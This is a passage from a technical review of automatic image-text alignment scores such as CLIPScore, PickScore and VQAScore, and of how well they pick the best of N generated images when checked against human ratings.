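Some of Winoground's difficulty is unrelated to binding. A few captions depend on idioms or on which reading of a sentence is more natural, and humans had an image score of only 41% on those captions. Newer encoders also do badly on later tests with fewer of these confounds.

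### What newer encoders change

*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP and two newer model families that share its two-network design, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. The test images were computer-drawn scenes of simple solids, and the two images in each pair differed only in the swapped property. Averaged over swaps of colour, size, material and quantity, group scores ranged from 1.4% for CLIP to 8.5% for the smaller Perception Encoder, all below the 16.7% expected from random scoring. The larger Perception Encoder scored 3.8%.

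Miranda and colleagues then left the encoders alone and changed only the comparison. Their method

1. cuts the image into many overlapping crops;
2. splits the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", and keeps the full caption too;
3. finds the best-matching crop for each phrase;
4. averages those best similarities.

Average group scores rose to between 25% and 56%. On colour swaps, CLIP went from 1.5% to 76.5%, and the larger Perception Encoder from 5.8% to 97.4%. So even the original CLIP can distinguish a red cube from a blue one, and much of the misbinding arises when a whole scene is encoded as one vector. The crops do some of the binding, since a crop that shows only the cube excludes the sphere's colour. But a small network that Miranda and colleagues trained on the encoders' separate patch and word vectors also improved matching on these scenes, without any cropping.

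Size and quantity stayed hard, with no model scoring above about 20% on either. The experiment didn't test position, where cropping would probably not help, because finding a red cube in one crop and a blue sphere in another doesn't show which was on the left. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues also compared image regions with words and found no benefit, but they were grading ordinary captions, where a swapped colour seldom separates a good caption from a bad one.

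*Auto-Comp* (2026), an automated set of binding tests, found that models trained with SigLIP's objective consistently beat those trained with CLIP's, though both failed often. Adding a realistic setting around the objects almost always made colour binding worse. Generated images usually have such a setting, so results on bare cubes and spheres may overstate how well these encoders bind colours in generated images.

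*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) tested CLIP on an image of a red square and a green circle, paired with the text "a green square". CLIP's attention, a map of the image regions that contribute most to the match, was split between the red square, which has the right shape, and the green circle, which has the right colour. This is only one example, but split attention of this kind could lead CLIP to give a misbound image a high score.

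### Scores trained on human preferences

PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between generated images. ImageReward instead adds a scoring layer to BLIP and trains the model on images that people ranked. All three scores therefore reflect what people like about an image as well as whether it fits the prompt.

Training a scorer on human preference data can help considerably on general prompts. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, by Lin, Pathak and colleagues, reports an AUROC on DrawBench, a set of varied test prompts, of 49.1% for CLIPScore and 72.3% for PickScore, although PickScore also starts from a larger CLIP model. The advantage nearly disappears on Winoground, where the image scores were 7.8% for HPSv2, 12.5% for PickScore and 15.3% for ImageReward, compared with 11.5% for CLIPScore with a larger CLIP model than Thrush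 and colleagues had used.

*GenAI-Bench* attributes these errors to the underlying models, which already treat prompts as bags of words, and suggests that the preference data may contain few compositional prompts. In best-of-N, a score that rewards both beauty and fit to the prompt can also rank an unusually attractive image with swapped colours above a plainer one with the right colours. A larger N makes such an image more likely to appear among the candidates.

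### VQAScore asks whether the image shows the prompt

Lin and colleagues introduced VQAScore as an alternative that needs no human ratings. It takes a model trained to answer questions about images and computes

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no."),

with the prompt in place of {text}. Models of this sort produce an answer by assigning a probability to every possible next word. VQAScore reads off the probability of "Yes" without waiting for the model to commit to an answer, so two images that would both get a "Yes" can still have different scores.

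CLIP encodes an image as a single vector of a few hundred numbers before it sees any prompt, and uses that same vector for every caption. A question-answering model keeps the image as a sequence of patch vectors and processes them alongside the words of the question, so the words "red" and "cube" can each draw on the patches that show the cube. In CLIP-FlanT5, which Lin and colleagues trained for VQAScore, the question also changes how the model represents the patches. In LLaVA-1.5, a popular open model, the patches come before the question, so the question cannot change how they are represented.

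The results on Winoground fit this account. The image score was 57.5% with CLIP-FlanT5 and 41.3% with LLaVA-1.5, against 11.5% with CLIPScore. Both question-answering models use patch features from a CLIP image encoder, so here again CLIP had information about binding that the single-vector comparison lost. Two-way processing may explain only part of the gap between the two models. They shared a training recipe and 665,000 training examples, but CLIP-FlanT5 also has a different language model, which had already been fine-tuned on more than 400 language datasets.

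An image score of 57.5% means that VQAScore picked the right image in at most 79% of the individual choices, so it was wrong at least one time in five when choosing between a correct image and one with the bindings swapped. Winoground uses photographs, and the error rate may differ for generated images, but a scorer with errors like these can easily rank some misbindings first.

*GenAI-Bench* documents three kinds of failure, found by going through images on which VQAScore and human raters disagreed:

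- **Larger counts.** VQAScore counts a few objects reasonably well but struggles as the number grows.
- **Small details.** It can overlook something the prompt asks for when that thing takes up only a small part of the image.
- **Ambiguous wording.** It took "two shoes" to mean two pairs of shoes, and "towards the left" to mean the left of the swan in the picture instead of the viewer's left.

These are examples, and nobody counted how often each occurs. Missed details and miscounts should add noise to best-of-N selection, so a wrong image sometimes ties with or beats a right one. A misread prompt should do more harm, because the misreading applies to every candidate. If the scoring model interprets "two shoes" as two pairs, images with four shoes will score highest, and each extra candidate raises the chance of selecting one. *GenAI-Bench* suggests higher image resolution and stronger language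 models as remedies. VQAScore did agree with people more often on every skill tested, including counting, when it used GPT-4o as the question-answering model.

### One question or several

A VLM judge can evaluate the whole prompt at once, as VQAScore does, or answer a separate question about each part. TIFA, which Karthik and colleagues used for selection, takes the second approach and scores an image by the share of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions that the VLM answers correctly. The Davidsonian Scene Graph breaks the prompt into objects, attributes and relations, then asks about each.

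Five questions would cover the whole prompt "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere". With correct answers, the images from the earlier example score as follows.

| Image | Cube? | Sphere? | Cube red? | Sphere blue? | Cube left of sphere? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube left of a blue sphere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5/5 |
| Red cube right of a blue sphere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4/5 |
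| Blue cube left of a red sphere | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 3/5 |
| Red cube alone | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2/5 |

Only the true match gets full marks, and the answers show what is wrong with each of the other images. This works only if the questions are specific enough and the VLM answers them correctly. If the third question were "Is anything red?" and the fourth "Is anything blue?", the image with swapped colours would also score 5/5. If the VLM answered the last question wrongly for three in ten of the images with reversed positions, those images would tie with the true matches, and the picker would choose among them at random. Five questions allow only six different scores, so ties are common.

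Lin and colleagues found that the questions often go wrong on complicated prompts. For a caption in which one person talks on the phone happily while another sits angrily, the Davidsonian method generated the question "is the someone happy?". The answer is also yes for an image with the two moods swapped. The next table compares the approaches on Winoground. The first three question-based rows use the same VLM, CLIP-FlanT5, so the differences between their scores come from the questions.

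| Method | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIPScore | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Davidsonian, with CLIP-FlanT5 | 11.5% | 9.8% |
| TIFA, with CLIP-FlanT5 | 19.3% | 16.0% |
| VQAScore, with CLIP-FlanT5 | 57.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4-Vision, prompted to give a rating | 49.0% | 36.3% |

The table slightly understates how well TIFA and the Davidsonian method would rerank images. Winoground requires the right image to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure, but in reranking, a random choice between two tied images would be right half the time. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. A current VLM would write better questions and answer them more accurately, and it is unclear how much of VQAScore's lead would then remain.

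### The tendency to answer yes

Question-answering models answer "yes" too often. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 leaned towards "Yes" on 80% of the Davidsonian questions for Winoground whose correct answer was "No". *VaPR* (2025) found the same tendency in versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on a test with paired images and questions. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced it, and in some cases tipped the models towards "No". *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that generative VLMs overwhelmingly agreed with false statements about an image, and that contrastive encoders such as CLIP did so less. Neither rewording the prompt nor asking for step-by-step reasoning reliably helped the generative models.

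A uniform bias towards "yes" does little harm when images are ranked by the probability of "yes". Suppose the bias multiplies the odds of "yes" by ten for every image. An image that should score 50% then scores 91%, and one that should score 80% scores 98%. The order is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 7, so noise can more easily change the order. Such a bias could be one reason scores cluster near 1.0, as Kasaei and colleagues observed. If the ranking uses only the word "yes", both images pass and tie. A system that accepts any image above a fixed threshold will also accept more wrong images.

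A bias toward "yes" is a serious problem for reranking when it is stronger for some errors than for others. A model may readily answer "no" when the sphere is missing, but "yes" when the sphere is present in the wrong position. The extra "yes" answers then go mainly to misbindings, which rank above images with more obvious faults and compete directly with the true matches.

*EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a collection of human annotations for generated images, comes with a correction. It asks the VLM about each element twice, once proposing the right answer and once the wrong one, and computes

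S = (P_T + 1 − P_F) / 2,

where P_T is the probability that the model agrees with the right answer and P_F the probability that it agrees with the wrong one. A model that agrees with everything has P_T = P_F = 1 and scores every image 0.5, so blanket agreement no longer earns high marks. The correction cannot restore information that the model lacks, however. If it really takes the sphere to be on the right when it is on the left, it will answer both versions of the question consistently and wrongly.

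### How far the scores agree with people

*GenAI-Bench* measured how well scores agree with human ratings on 1,600 prompts from professional designers, with images from six generators. The basic prompts involve objects, attributes, scenes and relations, while the advanced ones add counting, comparison or logic. Three people rated each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt. Pairwise accuracy is the share of all pairs of rated images that a score orders the same way as the human ratings, counting a tie as a third possible outcome. Because of the ties, guessing "higher" or "lower" at random would agree with people in fewer than half of the pairs.

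| Score (2024) | All prompts | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 49.6% | 49.4% | 49.1% |
| CLIPScore | 50.8% | 47.4% | 49.8% |
| ImageReward | 56.6% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| PickScore | 57.1% | 58.2% | 53.7% |
| VQAScore, with CLIP-FlanT5 | 64.1% | 63.7% | 59.6% |
| VQAScore, with GPT-4o | not given | 69.2% | 66.2% |

VQAScore leads throughout, and using GPT-4o instead of CLIP-FlanT5 adds another 5.5 percentage points on basic prompts and 6.6 on advanced ones. The paper comes from the group that developed VQAScore, so an outside comparison is useful. Kasaei and colleagues published one in 2025 using images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and several methods built on them. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

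| What the prompt tests | Best score | VQAScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score, 0.772 | 0.678 | 0.282 |
| Shape | ImageReward, 0.520 | 0.405 | 0.291 |
| Texture | ImageReward, 0.734 | 0.701 | 0.535 |
| Position in two dimensions | VQAScore, 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.369 |
| Position in three dimensions | Davidsonian, 0.427 | 0.339 | 0.315 |
| Other relations | HPS, 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.439 |
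| Number of objects | TIFA, 0.526 | 0.473 | 0.223 |
| Several of these at once | VQAScore, 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.276 |

DA Score uses a question for each object together with its attribute, which may explain why it does best on colour. Separate questions do much better here than on Winoground, probably because prompts about a few coloured objects are easy to split into sensible questions. There were about 300 images per type on average, so narrow leads mean little. Davidsonian's 0.427 for three-dimensional position is hardly different from the 0.416 of HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2. VQAScore's lead on two-dimensional position and CLIPScore's deficit on colour are wider. The best score for picking images therefore depends on the kind of prompt, and none is likely to be reliable for three-dimensional position, where even the best correlation is weak.

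### Ordering images of the same prompt

Best-of-N reranking needs a score that can rank images made by one generator from the same prompt with different seeds, and neither comparison quite measures this. *GenAI-Bench* has 9,600 images, one from each of six generators for each of 1,600 prompts, which form about 46 million pairs. Only 24,000 of those pairs, about one in 1,900, show two images for the same prompt, and those two images always come from different generators.

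A score can agree with the correct labels across prompts just by tracking how hard each prompt is. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90% true matches, and half are hard, with 10%. A score that gives 1 to every image for an easy prompt and 0 to every image for a hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 over the whole collection. But it gives all candidates for a prompt the same score, so reranking with it is no better than choosing at random.

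This effect is faintly visible in the *GenAI-Bench* figures. VQAScore's accuracy is 64.1% on all prompts together, higher than on the basic or advanced prompts alone. That can happen only if it is more accurate on mixed pairs, where one image is for a basic prompt and the other is for an advanced one. Both people and VQAScore gave images for advanced prompts lower scores, so a mixed pair is often easy to order without examining the images closely. Reranking never involves mixed pairs because it compares images generated from the same prompt.

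A score's correlation with human ratings can also understate how well it picks the best candidate. Some prompts may get generally higher scores than others for reasons unrelated to the images, such as the prompt's length or wording. This lowers agreement with human ratings across prompts but doesn't affect reranking, because it shifts every candidate for a prompt equally.

In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores fall as images of the same prompt contain more errors. Their test has 165 prompts with an average of 17 images each, sorted by number of errors, starting from none. Saxon and colleagues measured how well the scores followed this order with the Spearman correlation along every path from a correct image to increasingly wrong ones, signed so that 100 means perfect order.

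The part of the test that most resembles a set of candidates used errors that generators had actually made when given the prompt. CLIPScore scored 69.3 there. TIFA scored between 64.0 and 71.6 depending on the VLM that answered its questions, and the Davidsonian method between 54.2 and 73.0, leaving out one VLM that did badly with both. CLIPScore therefore did about as well as methods that need far more compute. The question-based methods had a clearer advantage on images made by deleting or changing parts of the prompt, where the best of them scored 85.1 and CLIPScore 75.0.

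This result differs from Winoground's because the two tests involve different errors. Saxon and colleagues counted missing objects along with wrong attributes and relations, and a bag-of-words scorer detects missing objects well. CLIPScore can rank an image with three errors below an image with one and still fail to distinguish a misbinding from a true match.

CLIPScore also ranked first on these real errors by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart a score places two groups of images. This result deserves less weight because the statistic ignores which group scored higher, and when each group is a single image, any difference between the two scores gives the maximum value. Many of the groups were small, with 3.4 images on average, which favours any score that rarely produces ties. The test did not include VQAScore, and it gives equal weight to order throughout the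 list, while best-of-N uses only the top image.

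## Human ratings of images chosen from 3, 9 and 50 or more candidates

Two human-labelled datasets have enough images per prompt to show how the chosen image changes as the number of candidates grows. GenAI-Rank has nine images per prompt from each of two generators, and TIA2 has fifty per prompt from one generator. People labelled every candidate in both datasets, so the chosen image always has a human label.

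### Three and nine candidates from DALL-E 3 and SD-XL

GenAI-Rank, part of *GenAI-Bench*, uses 800 prompts chosen at random from the benchmark's 1,600. For each prompt, it has nine images from DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model, and nine from SD-XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. Three people rated each of the 14,400 images from 1 to 5, for a total of 43,200 ratings. A 5 means the image matches the prompt exactly, 4 that it has a few minor discrepancies, 3 several minor ones, 2 significant ones, and 1 that it doesn't match at all.

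The table gives the average ratings on the advanced prompts, which need counting, comparison or logic. The top row is the average without reranking. The bottom row is the average when the image with the highest human rating is chosen, so no automatic method can score higher. VQ², like the Davidsonian method, turns the prompt into questions.

| Picker | DALL-E 3, 3 images | DALL-E 3, 9 images | SD-XL, 3 images | SD-XL, 9 images |
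|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.77 | 3.77 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| CLIPScore | 3.79 | 3.73 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| HPSv2 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.11 | 3.15 |
| VQ² | 3.79 | 3.79 | 3.06 | 3.08 |
| PickScore | 3.82 | 3.81 | 3.13 | 3.17 |
| ImageReward | 3.82 | 3.83 | 3.10 | 3.15 |
| Davidsonian | 3.83 | 3.84 | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| VQAScore | 3.92 | 4.05 | 3.15 | 3.29 |
| Human ratings | 4.18 | 4.46 | 3.38 | 3.70 |

Using VQAScore to choose among three DALL-E 3 images raises the human rating by 0.15 points out of a possible 0.41, or 37%. With nine images, the gain is 0.28 out of 0.69, or 41%. The shares for SD-XL are nearly the same, at 36% and 40%.

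If a picker's scores and the human ratings followed a joint normal distribution, the picker would capture the same share of the possible gain at every N. Encouragingly, VQAScore comes close to this, with no sign of a plateau or reversal up to nine candidates. But the winner of nine outscores only 90% of the generator's images on average, so these ratings provide little evidence about the top 1%, where a reversal might begin.

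Ranking by CLIPScore raised the average human rating of DALL-E 3 images by 0.02 points with three candidates and lowered it by 0.04 with nine. For SD-XL, it raised the average by 0.04 with either three or nine candidates, although the possible gain nearly doubled between the two. *GenAI-Bench* describes ranking by CLIPScore as giving the same or lower ratings, which fits the DALL-E 3 results better than the SD-XL results. On basic prompts, CLIPScore ranking raised SD-XL's average from 3.80 to 3.86 with three candidates and to 3.92 with nine.

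Human ratings also fell for images chosen by some other scores when the number of DALL-E 3 candidates rose from three to nine. On the advanced prompts, ratings fell by 0.02 for HPSv2 and 0.01 for PickScore. On the basic prompts, they fell from 4.56 to 4.52 for ImageReward. These changes are tiny, but they all occurred on DALL-E 3, the stronger generator. Ratings did not fall for any score on SD-XL, or for any of the three question-based scores on either generator.

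One possible explanation is that the two generators make different kinds of errors. SD-XL has much lower ratings and probably omits objects more often, and even a bag-of-words scorer can reject an image with a missing object. If more of DALL-E 3's errors are too subtle for such a scorer to detect, extra candidates would help it less. Weak scorers would then become less useful as generators improve. The ratings can't confirm this, because the raters did not record what was wrong with each image.

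Reranking did not raise SD-XL to the level of DALL-E 3. Even when human ratings were used to pick the best of nine SD-XL images, the average rating on advanced prompts was 3.70, compared with 3.77 for a single DALL-E 3 image. On basic prompts, the averages were 4.41 for SD-XL and 4.51 for DALL-E 3.

### Is CLIPScore's fall larger than the noise?

The published averages have no error bars, but a later study allows an estimate. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, reanalysed GenAI-Rank with newer pickers. One picker achieved 38.0% of the possible gain over 1,600 sets of nine images, with a 95% interval from 33.9% to 42.0%. The possible gain averages 0.62 rating points across both generators, so the interval's margin of about four percentage points is equivalent to about 0.025 rating points.

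The averages for basic, advanced and all prompts imply that roughly 520 of the 800 prompts are advanced. The advanced DALL-E 3 figures therefore rest on about a third as many sets, which widens the margin of error to about 0.045 points. On this rough estimate, the true effect of choosing among nine images with CLIPScore is between a loss of 0.08 points and no change. The fall of 0.06 points from three to nine images has a wider margin, about as large as the fall itself, because both averages are uncertain.

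Seven scores, two generators and two kinds of prompt also give 28 averages for nine images, and this is the only one below the random baseline. The lowest of 28 noisy averages is usually lower than its true value, so the data don't establish a reversal. They do show that CLIPScore is much worse at picking images than VQAScore, whose lead of 0.32 points with nine images is about five times the margin of error for such a difference.

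A proper interval would be easy to compute because the images and their human ratings are available in *GenAI-Image-Ranking-800*, on the Hugging Face account zhiqiulin. With the subset formula described earlier, the same ratings would also give the average rating at every N from 1 to 9, instead of only at 3 and 9.

The human row is also biased. Each image's rating is an average over three people, and choosing the highest of nine averages favours images that those three people happened to overrate. If nine images were equally good and their average ratings varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the top one would still be rated 0.3 points higher than a random one. *GenAI-Bench* reports good agreement among its image raters, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but not enough to rule out this effect. The true gain available is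 probably somewhat below 0.69 points, and VQAScore's share of it somewhat above 41%.

### From ratings to match rates

An average rating can rise without any rise in the match rate. VQAScore's gain of 0.28 points could come from ratings rising from 4 to 5 on 28% of prompts, which would make all of those images matches, or from 2 to 3 on 28% of prompts, which would add no matches. The share of chosen images that every rater gave a 5 would be much closer to a match rate, and the released ratings are enough to calculate it.

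The ratings also mix misbindings with every other kind of error. One prompt in the benchmark begins "a silver spoon lies to the left of a golden fork". A rating of 3 for that prompt could mean swapped colours, reversed positions or a badly drawn fork. Splitting the prompts into basic and advanced ones doesn't isolate binding either, because both groups include prompts that test it. The spoon and fork prompt is classed as basic. The prompt "one person wearing a white shirt and the other five wearing blue shirts" is classed as advanced because it involves counting, but it also tests which shirts have which colour.

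The advanced column shows that the best picker of 2024 gained most in absolute terms on prompts that need some reasoning, at least for DALL-E 3, whose ratings on basic prompts started at 4.51 and had little room to rise. The column should not be read as a measurement of misbinding.

### Fifty labelled images per prompt

TIA2, the collection of Kim and colleagues whose error rates appeared above, goes from nine images per prompt to fifty, all from Stable Diffusion 2.1. It has three sets of prompts:

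- 300 prompts name two objects, such as "a realistic photo of a deer and a truck", and cover every pair among 25 kinds of object. People judged 39% of these images good.
- 150 prompts ask for between one and six objects of a single kind. Here 43% of the images were good.
- 100 mixed prompts come from existing collections, with 47% good.

An image counts as good if at least two of its three annotators rated it good. They judged the match with the prompt first, and marked an image down for poor quality only where it affected the match.

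Kim and colleagues call the two-object set "composition", but its prompts assign no colours, positions or other relations. An image can fail by omitting an object or fusing the two, but neither error is a misbinding. The mixed set includes ten colour prompts and ten spatial prompts, too few to show much about any one picker.

Average precision is the main measure of the highest-scoring images. For the top five, each good image gets a value equal to the share of images from the first rank down to its own that are good, and average precision is the mean of those values. If the good images are first, third and fourth, the values are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the mean is 0.81. If they are third, fourth and fifth, the mean is 0.48, although three of the five images are good in both cases. The measure suits best-of-N fairly well because it gives most weight to the first rank.

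Each cell below gives the average precision in the top 5, 10 and 25 of the fifty images.

| Picker | Two objects | Counting | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.579, 0.554, 0.516 | 0.570, 0.556, 0.519 | 0.648, 0.642, 0.616 |
| CLIP | 0.737, 0.699, 0.641 | 0.622, 0.600, 0.550 | 0.674, 0.667, 0.635 |
| ImageReward | 0.785, 0.747, 0.699 | 0.611, 0.605, 0.570 | 0.755, 0.740, 0.708 |
| PickScore | 0.848, 0.811, 0.741 | 0.711, 0.702, 0.650 | 0.779, 0.763, 0.706 |

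Every score has a higher average precision in the top 5 than in the top 25, but much of this rise may come from the measure rather than from stricter selection. Average precision has several definitions, and under the one given above, a shorter list gets a higher value even when the order is random. If 39% of the images for every prompt were good, a random order would average about 0.46 in the top 25 and 0.56 in the top 5.

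That is a rise of 0.10, and the rises in the two-object column are between 0.06 and 0.11. So the table is less encouraging than it seems. It doesn't show a reversal among the top five images, but it also doesn't show that the share of good images keeps rising towards the top. Counting the good images at each rank would show how the share changes.

Comparing scores at the same cut-off is safer. On two-object prompts, PickScore leads BLIP-2 by 0.23 in the top 25 and by 0.27 in the top 5, so the choice of picker matters slightly more as selection gets stricter. BLIP-2's 0.579 in the top 5 is barely above the 0.56 of a random order. Its scores carry some information across all fifty images, with an AUROC of 0.613, but apparently very little of it helps at the top of the ranking.

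### Prompts on which errors outscore matches

Averages over a set of prompts also hide how much a score's accuracy varies between prompts. Kim and colleagues published each score's AUROC on every two-object and counting prompt. On the prompt for six deer, CLIP's AUROC is 0.20, compared with 0.5 for random scores, so a wrong image outscores a right one four times in five.

AUROC determines exactly what happens with two candidates. If a single image is a match with probability p, both are matches with probability p², and exactly one is with probability 2p(1 − p). In the second case, the picker chooses the match with probability A, the AUROC. So

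match rate with two candidates = p² + 2p(1 − p)A.

When A = 0.5, this equals p. Suppose 10% of a generator's images for six deer were right. With CLIP's AUROC of 0.20, choosing between two images would give a correct one only 4.6% of the time, less than half the rate for a single image. Going from one candidate to two lowers the match rate whenever AUROC is below 0.5, but the effect of a larger N depends on the highest scores.

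The next table shows how many prompts had an AUROC below 0.5, by number of objects requested. It leaves out four prompts whose labels were all the same, because AUROC can't be computed without at least one match and one error.

| Objects requested | Prompts | BLIP-2 | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 25 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 25 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
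| Four | 25 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Five | 24 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Six | 25 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| All | 146 | 51 | 37 | 35 | 15 |

PickScore is above 0.5 for every prompt that asks for two, three or four objects, but falls below 0.5 on a third of those that ask for five. A score with no information about the number of objects would fall below 0.5 on about half the prompts. BLIP-2 and ImageReward have almost exactly that failure rate on prompts for six objects, and CLIP is not much better. If a user asked for six objects and reranked the images with one of these scores, the choice would be mostly random with respect to the count.

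The values in individual cells are less reliable than the overall pattern. If only five of the fifty images are matches, a score unrelated to correctness would still get an AUROC below 0.23 or above 0.77 about one time in twenty, so the extreme values for single prompts may come from a few unusual images. BLIP-2 and ImageReward also have low AUROCs on the six deer prompt, at 0.20 and 0.23, but this is weak confirmation because they scored the same fifty images.

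Even so, the scores don't all fail on the same prompts. For six airplanes, CLIP has an AUROC of 0.91 and ImageReward has 0.14. For six chairs, CLIP has 0.80 and PickScore, the best of the four on average, has 0.18. The score that is best on average can therefore be the wrong choice for a particular prompt, and the user could not tell this from its output.

Two-object prompts are easier. CLIP falls below 0.5 on only 11 of 295 pairs, and its lowest score, 0.44, is close enough to 0.5 that the difference could be chance. BLIP-2 falls below 0.5 on 63 pairs, about one in five, with a low of 0.25 for a cup and a frog. This fits the view that CLIP recognises objects well and struggles mostly when the prompt also specifies how many there are or how they are combined.

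### Choosing from 16, 64 and 256 images

Kim and colleagues also tried actual best-of-N selection with more candidates. They took 30 prompts from each of the three prompt sets, generated 16, 64 or 256 new images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and used each score to pick the best one. Among the picks shown in the paper, those made with BLIP-2 get visibly worse as N grows. Those made with the other scores are generally better, but some show objects only partly in view, and some of CLIP's look less realistic at the higher values of N.

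This is the earliest direct sign of overoptimization in best-of-N for images, and it comes from the score with the lowest average precision in the top 5 on all three sets. The selection formula would lead us to expect this, since a score with so little information about its top-ranked images can do little to keep its picks from getting worse. But a few displayed examples don't show how often a reversal happens.

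The human evaluation in the same experiment doesn't show how the quality of the chosen images changed with N. Annotators compared images chosen by one score with images chosen by TextNorm, a method proposed in the same paper, at the same N. TextNorm won at all three values of N, with two to three times as many wins as losses against ImageReward and PickScore on how well the images matched the prompt. That ratio would stay the same if both methods' choices worsened equally between 16 and 256 candidates. The annotators didn't compare BLIP-2's choices at 256 with its choices at 16, or count how many matched the prompt.

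The annotators also saw the top four images for each prompt instead of only the highest-scoring one, so the selection is less strict than N alone would imply. On average, the top four of 16 images outscore 85% of the generator's images, while the single best outscores 94%. With 256 candidates, these figures are 99% and 99.6%.

Cost is unlikely to be the main reason nobody has filled the gap. Labelling all 256 images for hundreds of prompts would be expensive, but a test for reversal needs labels only for the images the picker chooses. *GenAI-Bench* collected more than 80,000 ratings in about 800 hours of paid work. At that pace, collecting three ratings for each image one picker chooses at N = 16, 64 and 256 on 800 prompts would take about 72 hours.

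### Other human comparisons, from 2023 to 2026

*Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which introduced PickScore, had people compare images chosen from sets of 100. They preferred PickScore's choice to that of CLIP-H, a larger CLIP model, in 71.3% of cases, and to the image chosen by an aesthetic score in 85.1%. These are overall preferences, so some of PickScore's advantage over CLIP-H may come from visual appeal. Its choice also had a higher aesthetic score than CLIP-H's for 68.5% of the prompts. Like the TextNorm result, this compares selection methods at one value of N and doesn't show how many of the chosen images matched their prompts.

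*What You See is What You Read?* (2023), which introduced VQ², comes closer to an absolute measure. The study reranked existing images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 and reported the human-labelled quality of the top image for each prompt on a scale up to 100. On DrawBench, quality with version 2.1 rose from 59.0 for a random image to 78.0 with CLIP, 82.0 with VQ² and 87.0 with a fine-tuned version of PaLI, a Google vision-language model. With version 1.4, a random image scored 66.7, CLIP and PaLI both reached 77.4, and VQ² reached 87.1.

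CLIP's gains here are much larger than any of its gains on GenAI-Rank, and VQ², which nearly matches or beats PaLI here, is among the weakest pickers there. DrawBench's prompts are probably easier to satisfy than the ones professional designers wrote for *GenAI-Bench*, and the two studies used different models to answer VQ²'s questions. A picker's gain on one set of prompts is evidently a poor predictor of its gain on another.

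Chang and colleagues applied two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, to the nine-image sets of GenAI-Rank. The model either rated each image alone from 1 to 10, chose the best of all nine shown in one message, or compared the images two at a time, with every pair shown in both orders. The table gives the share of the possible gain in human rating that each picker captured. The shares for the older scores are calculated from the leads over them that Chang and colleagues report.

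| Picker | Share of possible gain, nine images |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 6% |
| ImageReward | 15% |
| HPSv2.1 | 15% |
| PickScore | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, all images in one message | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, each image rated alone | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, pairs in both orders | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, all images in one message | 39% |
| VQAScore | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, pairs in both orders | 46% |

VQAScore performs surprisingly well. The smaller VLM does not beat it however the question is asked. The larger VLM, when shown each pair in both orders, beats it by 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.4 to 11.6). Even the best picker in the table misses most of the possible gain, though rater noise makes the shortfall look larger than it is.

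Another problem with showing all the images at once is that the choice depends heavily on their order. When Chang and colleagues reordered the same nine images, the smaller model changed its choice in 64% of the sets and the larger one in 55%. The smaller model's two choices differed by 0.48 rating points on average, compared with a difference of 0.62 points between the best image and a random one.

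In the same study, the smaller VLM, shown each pair in both orders, captured 64% of the possible gain when HPSv2.1 scores were used to measure it on sets of eight images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When human ratings of the older images were used, the share was 38%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the generators differ and HPSv2.1 has no rater noise. Still, anyone who saw only the automatic result would probably expect too much from reranking.

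Testing new pickers on old images doesn't show how well reranking works with new generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1 dates from 2022, and SD-XL and DALL-E 3 from 2023, and their mix of errors may be quite different from that of current models. *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) includes best-of-N in a blind comparison of four methods on the newer FLUX.1-dev. Twenty volunteers gave 400 answers about which method's image best fitted the prompt, and chose the best-of-N image 20.75% of the time, a little below the 25% expected if the four methods were equally good. The other three methods also search for better images, so the comparison doesn't measure how much best-of-N improves on a single unselected image, or the effect of changing N. The main source of people's right-or-wrong verdicts on images from a newer generator is Bhatnagar, whose labellers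 looked through up to eight images per prompt until they found a correct one.

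## Best-of-16 with a VLM picker, checked by people

Bhatnagar had people judge the images that a VLM picked from sixteen candidates, so the study comes closer than any other here to measuring match rates under best-of-N with a recent picker. The study's own question is slightly different: how many images from a base model are worth one image from a version trained further with reinforcement learning (RL)? The base model is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its RL version was rewarded for images that passed the automatic checks in GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions.

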